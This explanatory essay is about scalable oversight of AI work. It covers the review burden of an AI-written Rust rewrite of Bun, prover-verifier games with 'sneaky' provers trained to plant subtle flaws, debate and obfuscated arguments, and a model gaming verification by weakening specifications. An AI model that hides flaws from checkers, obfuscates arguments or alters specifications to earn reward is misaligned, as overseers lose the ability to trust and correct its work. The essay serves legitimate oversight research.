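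Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 27.2% mentioned unnecessary complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain, and 26.6% mentioned the amount of code. One respondent pointed out that duplication is hard to spot for someone who sees only the changed files. A new function can look reasonable in those files even though the program already has one that does the same job.

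### How long would it take to read the Bun rewrite?

Reading the 1,009,272 lines that the Bun rewrite added would take about 2,020 hours, or roughly a working year, at 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace the Cisco study recommends. At 300 lines an hour, it would take about 3,360 hours. Checking a translation properly also means reading the original 535,496 lines, which adds another 1,070 hours even at the faster pace.

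A project could hire more reviewers, but keeping up with the eleven-day rewrite as it happened would have meant reading almost 92,000 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, that would take 23 people reading for eight hours each. Reviewers tire after about an hour, though. If each could manage two hours of careful review a day, the project would have needed about 92 people who all understood Bun.

Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so reading the code would have been about a third as much work as writing it. AI reduced the writing to eleven days of one engineer's supervision and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, but it did not make people read faster. Reviewing the code therefore became more work for people than producing it, even though the translation was mechanical and nobody was trying to hide anything.

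So the project relied on preparation, AI reviewers and spot checks. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the process on three files. Later, Sumner read part of the code and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the translation guide. Checking a sample of the code and of the reviewers' work can show that the process is generally sound, but not that the reviewers caught any particular flaw.

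The Rust compiler also did some of the checking. It enforces rules that prevent many memory errors, except in blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe". By July 2026 those blocks contained about 27,000 of the program's 780,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person could read them in 54 hours, which is realistic. But checking for memory errors covers only one class of error, and the compiler had accepted the code behind all nineteen regressions.

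After the merge, Sumner's team released the new version as an optional preview, and Claude reviewed its security in eleven rounds. The team also used fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for failures. The fuzzing ran the parts of Bun that interpret code and data files 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. In June, Anthropic moved its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the Rust version. According to Sumner, it started slightly faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

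### Do tests and gradual release make full reading unnecessary?

A defender of the Bun rewrite could say that 2,000 hours of reading would have been a waste. The tests caught most of the errors before the merge, and early users found others in time for the team to fix them before the official release. Reading might not have caught those anyway. For instance, the missing instruction in the release build came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, and a tired reader partway through a million lines could easily have overlooked it. For honest mistakes in this project, the argument seems right to me.

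But Bun had advantages that most AI-written code lacks. Its tests already existed, and because they were in a third language, TypeScript, the team could run the same ones on the old and new versions. The team could also use the old version as a reference for the correct behavior. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and the agent that writes it often writes its tests as well. One practitioner in the survey complained that AI-generated tests often use made-up data or check things that are always true, while appearing to cover everything.

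Tests also miss most of what reviewers find. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from industrial code reviews and 371 from student ones, and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Tests that check only behavior can't detect these defects, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. The other 25% may include the defects that matter most, so relying on tests alone doesn't necessarily lose three quarters of the value of review. But when nobody fixes confusing code, the next change to it is harder to review.

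Gradual release has a different weakness, because it works only if somebody notices the failure. People discovered Bun's reduced limit on file names because real projects hit it and crashed. Honest mistakes often show up this way, since they are scattered through the program and thousands of users try different things. A deliberate flaw could have no visible effect for nearly everyone. If it copied one company's passwords on one particular day, the tests would pass and the preview users would have nothing to report. Going back to the previous version would remove the flaw, but whoever received the passwords would still have them.

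## Can a model be trained to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify?

A model can be trained to do this on grade-school mathematics, with some loss of accuracy. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a large model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could verify, and people checking under time pressure also found those solutions easier to check. It is much less clear whether this would work for large programs, advanced proofs or plans, because the training depends on knowing the right answers.

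If reviewers can't read faster, an alternative is to change how the model writes. But a model trained on people's ratings of clarity may learn to look clear without being clear. The OpenAI method tries to avoid this by also training a model to deceive the checker, so that the checker learns to recognize deception.

### How the game works

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a game between two small neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, but is too weak to do so alone. The prover, which is more capable, sends the verifier a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the true answer is yes, and for deceiving it when the true answer is no.

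In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the grid. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus when there was one. When there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered no. The prover never became trustworthy, but this did no harm because the verifier could check each message.

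A high score doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, meaning that no prover can fool it. For example, the verifier may rely on a difference in how its prover writes when defending a wrong answer, and a new prover might not write that way. Anil and colleagues therefore stopped training the verifier, then attacked it by training the prover further and by searching directly for messages that the verifier would accept. In the grid experiment, the verifier's precision was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the direct search. A verifier trained only with cooperative provers had a precision of 0 against both.

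### Why does the verifier move first?

Players in this game "move" by committing to a strategy, and the order matters a great deal. If the prover commits first and its messages differ between true and false cases, the verifier can learn the difference and reject the false ones. The prover does better by sending the same useless message every time, which leaves the verifier guessing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of putting out so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. It resembles the worry about needless complexity, since the prover gains by making its messages uninformative.

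If the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover has to adapt to it. For example, if the verifier outputs yes only when it finds a blue plus at the position it receives, the prover's best response is to send the true position whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that, in their simplified version of the game, the stable outcomes when the verifier moves first are exactly the complete and sound ones.

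The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the problem. Otherwise, its best strategy for a problem whose answer is yes is to always say yes, and it never learns to check anything. If both sides commit at the same time, good outcomes are stable, but so are some bad ones. For example, if the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores all messages, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

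This suggests that an overseer should announce the standard of review before the work begins and not relax it if the work turns out to be hard to follow. If the overseer instead accepts whatever the prover submits and then tries to understand it, the prover has moved first.

### How OpenAI trained language models to play

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions of grade-school math problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes a solution and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Write *x* for a problem, π(*x*) for the prover's solution and *v* for the verifier's verdict, where 1 means "correct" and 0 means "incorrect". Their two conditions are then:

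- **Completeness:** for every *x*, the solution π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same model family and every *x*, if π′(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

This version of completeness requires the prover to be convincing and always right. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues looked for provers that were usually right and verifiers that were hard to fool. They judged correctness by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

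One model played both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it was rewarded for solutions that were correct and convincing. As the sneaky prover, it was told to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out, and was rewarded for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.

Each round of training began with a fresh verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using examples from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained a fresh prover against it in both roles. They added the sneaky prover's successful tricks to the next verifier's training examples, so the same tricks were less likely to work again. The prover and verifier trained on separate halves of the problems.

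The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role, helpful or sneaky. The verifier scores them, and each solution's centered score is its score minus the batch's average. Solutions with a centered score of zero or below get a reward of −1, whether they are right or wrong. The rest get their centered score as the reward if they suit the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and the negative of that score if they don't.

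Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the second and third solutions are correct. The average score is 3, so the centered scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The table shows what each solution would earn in each role.

| Centered score | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | Right | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
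| −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses the most points for the wrong solution that fooled the verifier. It also loses a point for the third solution, which was correct but unconvincing. This penalty discourages correct but baffling solutions, which training on correct answers alone does not do.

The rule can even favor a wrong solution over a right one. The helpful prover would lose only half a point for a wrong solution with a centered score of 0.5, which is less than it loses for the correct solution in the third row. This breaks an assumption in the paper's theorem that any solution that suits the prover's role earns more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues broke this assumption deliberately, to prioritize convincing the verifier.

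They also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developing different styles, which let the verifier recognize who had written a solution without checking the mathematics. By the end of the first round, a tiny model trained to guess which role had written a solution could do so almost perfectly. Under the signed relative convincingness reward, the tiny model did little better than chance by the last round.

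### Did the solutions become easier for people to check?

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments. For each model, half of the solutions each person saw were wrong. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors were slower at judging solutions from the model trained only for correct answers, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The model had begun to solve each question in several ways, and later its writing became mostly unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Some of the early decline in the contractors' performance may reflect length, since several solutions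 take longer to read than one. The decline was largest on the problems that the model often got wrong, which are the ones that most need checking.

The game reversed this. Over the rounds, the contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did as well as they had with the original model. The prover also got much better at mathematics, though OpenAI puts its gain at half of what training only for correct answers achieved.

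Kirchner and colleagues had not trained the prover to please people, and they were surprised that what helped a small model also helped human readers, even though it didn't make the solutions shorter. In one of OpenAI's examples, the original model works out the age of a girl's father in two short sentences. After five rounds of the game, the prover restates each fact from the problem before using it, and its solution is several times longer. Much of that text isn't needed to solve the problem, but it lets a hurried reader check each step without looking back at the question.

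### How much weaker can the verifier be?

The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it used only a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. For a question about the age of the same girl's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars.

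A verifier as large as the prover also failed. It didn't get harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. A very capable verifier may also be able to judge unclear solutions, so training would put little pressure on the prover to write clearly. The researchers didn't optimize their settings separately for each model size, so better tuning might change these limits.

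Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size could be fooled until the fifth round. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three kinds of attack, and soundness requires resisting every kind.

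### How good is the evidence that the sneaky prover fooled people?

The evidence that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's flaws is fairly weak. It comes only from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. If practice improved their later judgments, the true decline could be larger than the measured one, but if fatigue worsened them, there might have been no decline at all. The main study, which assigned solutions at random, didn't include the sneaky prover.

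There is better evidence that the flaws themselves became subtler. When GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece, the average piece improved over the rounds, while the worst piece remained bad. The sneaky prover was learning to put one flaw in otherwise sound work, and a reviewer who checks only a sample of steps is most likely to miss that kind of flaw.

Examples from the paper show the change. In an early solution about exam times, the sneaky prover claims that 45 + 90 = 110, that 3 × 60 = 150 and that 150 − 110 = 33. In a later one about painting rooms, nearly every step is right, but the prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the amount of paint needed from three gallons to four and each person's share of the cost from $75 to $100. Another solution from the same stage contains a less subtle error, giving November 11 days.

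The game also trains a model to deceive. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that training a powerful system to mislead a weaker one could also lead to the manipulation of people. In the OpenAI experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so releasing one would mean releasing the other, unless the developer trained the sneaky behavior away or trained the two provers separately.

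### What is the legibility tax?

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are checkable as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts this loss at about 20 percentage points in the OpenAI experiment, where the helpful prover solved around 60% of the problems and the model trained only for correctness solved around 80%.

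Some of this loss could be hard to avoid. If the prover can solve a problem with a method that the verifier can't follow, training rewards it for giving up that method. Grade-school problems nearly always have a simple method it can use instead, but harder problems might not, and the loss could be larger.

Some of the trade-off may come from the experiment's setup. The prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so it had no room for rough work. Its accuracy in the helpful role also fell toward the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to be wrong in the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic.

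Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found evidence of a similar trade-off in models that never played the game. They collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from twelve open models, showed two much weaker models progressively longer openings of each piece, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39.

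That relationship is loose and has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate and ranked first. Conciseness didn't guarantee helpfulness either. OpenReasoning-32B wrote about eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B, yet it ranked second for helpfulness and Gemma ranked seventh. Roytburg and colleagues used only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so their main measure reflects how well a weaker model can follow good work, not how well it can catch bad work.

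### Can a separate translator avoid the tax?

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to make the solution readable. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a solver only for correct answers. They then stopped training it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

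| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy was bound to match the solver's, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The close scores, 57.0% and 56.9%, differ by a single problem but therefore don't show that the tax has vanished. The table shows that the translator can copy an answer, which is necessary for the method to work, but making the solution checkable is harder.

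There is little evidence on that. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and print one example. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives the answer 168. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives the answer 126. The honest and deceptive solutions differ only in the last line, and both leave out the addition, which would have shown a reader which answer was right.

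The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those a faithful translator writes a tidy argument for a false answer. The training reward did little to discourage this. When the solver was wrong, a translation that convinced the verifier more than average lost some reward, but one that convinced it less than average always lost 2 points. In the batches of four that Kim and Lee used, the penalty for being more convincing is always less than 2, so the translator always did better by making the wrong answer at least slightly more convincing than average. Whether this harmed the verifier is unknown, but an overseer would want the translator to leave the solver's mistakes easy to see.

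The 22.3% for the ordinary game is a weak baseline. Kim and Lee reproduced the OpenAI method with much smaller models (Llama 2 7B as the prover and Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier) and changed several details of the training. They stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer keep up. Their gap of almost 35 points is far larger than the 20 they attribute to the original. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its poor score. A fairer comparison would let it reason first, as the solver does for the translator.

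Even a good translator only has to reach the solver's answer, not give the solver's reasons. This is acceptable if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. The rewrite is less useful if the overseer is worried about the solver's motives, since the translator may replace the suspicious part of the work with an innocent-looking argument of its own.

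### What if the verifier can ask questions?

In the OpenAI game, the prover submits its solution and the verifier judges it without asking questions. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a verifier can do much more if it can question the prover. In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses some of its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. A verifier that receives only one message can handle problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. An interactive proof lets it handle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which is thought to be a far larger class.

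Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the original game is too limited for this reason. They also show that its guarantee depends on narrow assumptions about which strategies the players may use. Without them, a stable outcome of the game may not be a valid proof system. In their version, the verifier asks questions over several rounds, and both sides, at least in theory, train on its worst mistakes instead of its average ones.

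They tested several such games on code. The verifier, GPT-4o mini, had to decide whether a short Python program met its description, and the prover was the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. The best games raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

Some of that gain may reflect a poorly trained comparison. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too much, and when Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, its accuracy rose a lot while the average accuracy of the games hardly changed. The corrected training did reduce the number of programs that the verifiers in the games got wrong every time. The practical training methods were also simpler than the theory calls for, and Hammond and Adam-Day say that their work should not be taken as guaranteeing safety. (Debate is another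 way of giving the verifier more than one message.)

Theories of interactive proofs usually assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, which isn't true of people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. In their protocol, a person asks an AI system for details and checks them one at a time, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

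One of their examples is a conference organizer checking that a schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has 400 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking 100 at random gives the organizer a 25% chance of finding the conflict. But an organizer who makes 100 checks per schedule and misreads 1% of the satisfied requirements as broken will wrongly reject about 63% of schedules that have no conflicts. Rechecking any requirement that looks broken would prevent most of these wrong rejections, which is easy with a schedule but harder with a step in an unfamiliar proof.

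Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, several small checks can meet a target for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort can't. This supports asking the author to divide the work into pieces that a person can check reliably. The result depends on assumptions about how much easier the small checks are, and no people took part in the simulations.

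### Could the verifier be impossible to fool?

A trained verifier always has weaknesses that a better prover might find. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead use a hand-written algorithm that is mathematically guaranteed to be sound. The model gives an answer and must then prove to this algorithm that the answer is right. They call a model self-proving if it can usually do this.

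Their test problem was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Paradise's lecture on the work, *Self-Proving Models* (2026), uses 92 and 78 as an example. The model answers 2 and supplies the numbers −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier confirms that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides 92 and 78 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the numbers, and a wrong answer can never pass.

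A small model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time. When it also learned from examples of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised the share it could prove to 96.7%, with 98.6% of answers correct. Learning to prove its answers therefore lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. An overseer who accepts only proved answers would have to reject the remaining 3.3%, but would never accept a wrong one. In this case, longer working made the result easier to verify, because the model needed the extra steps to find the proof.

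Few problems come with such a verifier. It is now common to reward models for answers that software can check, and Paradise presents this practice as a version of the same idea, but adds that the verifiers used so far have rarely been provably sound. A program's test suite, for instance, is not sound, because a program can pass every test and still contain mistakes that the tests don't cover.

Formal verification, in which software checks a proof that a program meets its specification, is the closest equivalent for code to the greatest-common-divisor verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a system that writes its own specifications, tries to write programs that provably meet them, and learns from the attempts that pass. Its verifier, Verus, checks programs in a subset of Rust and accepts only those that meet the specification.

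This moves the weak point to the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that a model can earn more reward by changing the specification. It can weaken the promised result until it is trivially true, exclude the difficult inputs, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The paper's remedy is a separate audit that can overrule the verifier. Neither method rewards the model for writing solutions that people can understand.

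### What if nobody knows the right answer?

The OpenAI game requires a trusted label for every solution, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on it. Grade-school math problems are unusually easy to label because each has one final answer, which software can compare with the answer key. A proof can't be labeled this way, because its conclusion is known from the start and only the reasoning can be wrong.

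Programs can be labeled correct or incorrect by running tests, but tests miss some flaws. A program with a flaw that the tests miss is labeled correct, so the helpful prover is rewarded for it and the verifier learns to accept it. The sneaky prover gets no reward for finding such flaws, because it is rewarded only for programs that fail the tests. The verifier therefore practices catching only the flaws that tests already catch, while overseers most need help with the ones that tests miss. It could still be useful if it learned something general about how bad code looks, or if the overseer used it on programs that have no tests.

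A translated math solution only has to end with the same number, but a readable version of a program has to behave the same way as the original on every input. If the overseer reads the translation but runs the original, any difference between the two could hide a flaw. If the overseer runs the translation instead, the original no longer matters for safety, but the translation itself has to be correct. The Bun rewrite, a translation of this kind, had regressions even though it passed all its tests.

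Many plans may have no trusted label until somebody has carried them out. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training could use signals that don't need an answer key, such as whether a model's solutions agree with one another, though a model can be consistently wrong. They also suggest that a model trained to write checkable solutions where answers are known might continue to do so where they aren't. They expect training on a wide range of subjects to help with this, but their experiment used only one set of math problems and couldn't test it.

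## Can a second AI find the flaw in an argument too long to read?

A second AI, acting as a critic, can sometimes find the flaw, and then a person or a weaker AI only has to check the step it points to. In experiments from 2026, critics helped some weaker AI judges tell right answers from wrong ones. But a long argument can contain a flaw that neither AI knows how to find. The best guarantees for that case cover only arguments whose conclusions would hold even if a few steps were false. Arguments that a program or plan contains nothing harmful usually don't meet that condition.

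Training a model to write for a weaker checker, as OpenAI did, requires known correct answers. Debate needs only a judge who can settle small questions, so it might also be useful for plans and other work that nobody knows how to grade.

### How debate works

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge with less time or knowledge decides who wins. The debaters narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

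*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large pull request. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The pull request's author traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The critic objects to one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the pull request.

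A critic can locate a mistake in a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose the prover claims that a calculation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes", and states what the calculation looks like at the halfway point. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake. The critic picks a half that does, and the two repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. A judge who checked 20 steps at random would have about one chance in 52,000 of finding a lone mistake.

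Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge decide any problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially many steps.

An interactive proof with a single prover covers the same class of problems, but only if the calculation is mathematically precise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result doesn't carry over when some steps depend on human judgment, because the verifier can ask for a judgment but can't inspect the process that produces it. The result for debate does carry over, which is why debate appeals to people who want to supervise AI.

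However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The critic must always know which half contains the mistake, no matter how hard that is to work out. Chen and colleagues also doubt that two AI systems would always be equally capable, or that one of them would always have a reason to tell the truth.

### What is an obfuscated argument?

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and made ambiguous statements whose meaning they changed later. New rules dealt with these tricks. For example, one rule let a debater question a saved copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy didn't know how the debate had gone since, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a statement.

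The researchers found no debate rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the few flawed steps are hidden among so many sound ones that neither debater can find them. Even if the dishonest debater confessed everything it knew, it couldn't point to the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the question is whether any smaller prime divides it. The honest debater says yes. It runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, and splits its case into the claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*.

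The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but it doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand steps. Nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of this size, so the honest debater has to guess each time the dishonest debater divides a claim.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it can't tell which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is sound and the other says contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so the judge would have to check a great many steps to tell them apart. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power for that, the debaters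 might as well write out their entire proofs and let a trained model check every line.

They call the example a "simplistic illustration" and don't expect it to defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look quite different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Failing to find an error would then be evidence for the proof but not for the dishonest argument.

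Honest and dishonest physics arguments showed no such difference. Honest ones could also be long, with conclusions that depended on nearly every claim. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

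A judge could reject every argument of this kind, but that would throw out many true conclusions. Experts are often right for reasons they can't break into steps a layperson could check, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up over years. The same is probably true of capable AI systems.

### Does it help to write out every step?

One response is to ban summaries. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol in which the prover writes out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find a flaw by going through the steps one at a time, so it never has to solve a problem the prover couldn't. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which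 no computer could finish.

Even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, the honest debater's work on an argument of *T* steps provably grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgments stays constant.

People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one example, the prover reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, the judge asks human raters, and the prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

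This version requires that small errors in the predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If no prediction is off by more than *δ*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kδ*, for some fixed number *K*. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² instead of *T*, the number of steps. But if the conclusion depends on every step, *K* can be about as large as *T*. For 400 steps, *K*² could be about 160,000, so it would be easier to read the whole argument.

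A fixed number of judgments can also be very large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of a disputed judgment. Mathematicians often choose such constants to keep a proof simple. A practical version would presumably use far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a version would work.

For code, the prover would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For the Bun rewrite, that documentation could easily be longer than the million lines of code. Brown-Cohen and Irving later described this requirement as a significant sacrifice compared with letting the debaters focus on a small part.

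The 2023 protocol explicitly covers plans that come with a long argument that they will work, provided that people could check the whole argument given enough time. But the full argument may be too long even for an AI to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that solves a problem quickly with rules of thumb from its training, when a version of the solution that people could judge might be as long as the model's entire training data. If a planner is good because it learned from millions of examples, the full arguments for its best plans may also be too long to write.

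The same post explores a way to expose a prover that claims to know things it doesn't. The critic makes up a similar problem to which it secretly knows the answer and gives it to a fresh copy of the prover. In the RSA example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask whether the result has a factor in a certain range. But for some hard problems, nobody can make up realistic examples with known answers. In the comments, a member of the team says they don't know how to make this protocol work.

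### What if the critic gives odds instead of naming the flaw?

Brown-Cohen and Irving first published prover-estimator debate with a colleague in 2025. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

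Suppose a false argument has 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't easily challenge these estimates, because 99 of them are only one point too low and it doesn't know which one is far too high. The critic wins if neither debater can find the flaw, so the prover no longer gains by hiding a flaw from both of them.

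The same tactic can defeat a true argument. A dishonest critic could make tiny errors in its estimates for 100 true subclaims, which together make the conclusion look doubtful. The prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and *M*(*z*) the conclusion that follows from them. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* > 0 and every random list *z*′ in which each answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

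P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*.

In other words, if each answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ*% chance of changing. The errors don't have to be independent. (The version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to change. If someone picks that quarter at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of changing, but the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

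If an argument needs all of its 400 steps, changing one at random gives each step a 0.25% chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion, so *ρ* is 400. Dividing the argument differently doesn't help. With 20 groups of 20 steps, *ρ* is 20 at each of two levels, and these multiply to give a difficulty of 400 again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover in this game has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, its expected score is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. They also prove that for any prover, there is a critic with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average score to roughly 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore does best by telling the truth. The limit doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the overseer miss a true conclusion but shouldn't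 make it accept a false one.

The guarantee has three important gaps. It holds on average over many questions, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer. The bound on the critic's work grows eightfold with each additional subclaim at a level, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows that a good critic exists by describing a calculation that uses the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find the critic some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising more capable systems should focus on learning.

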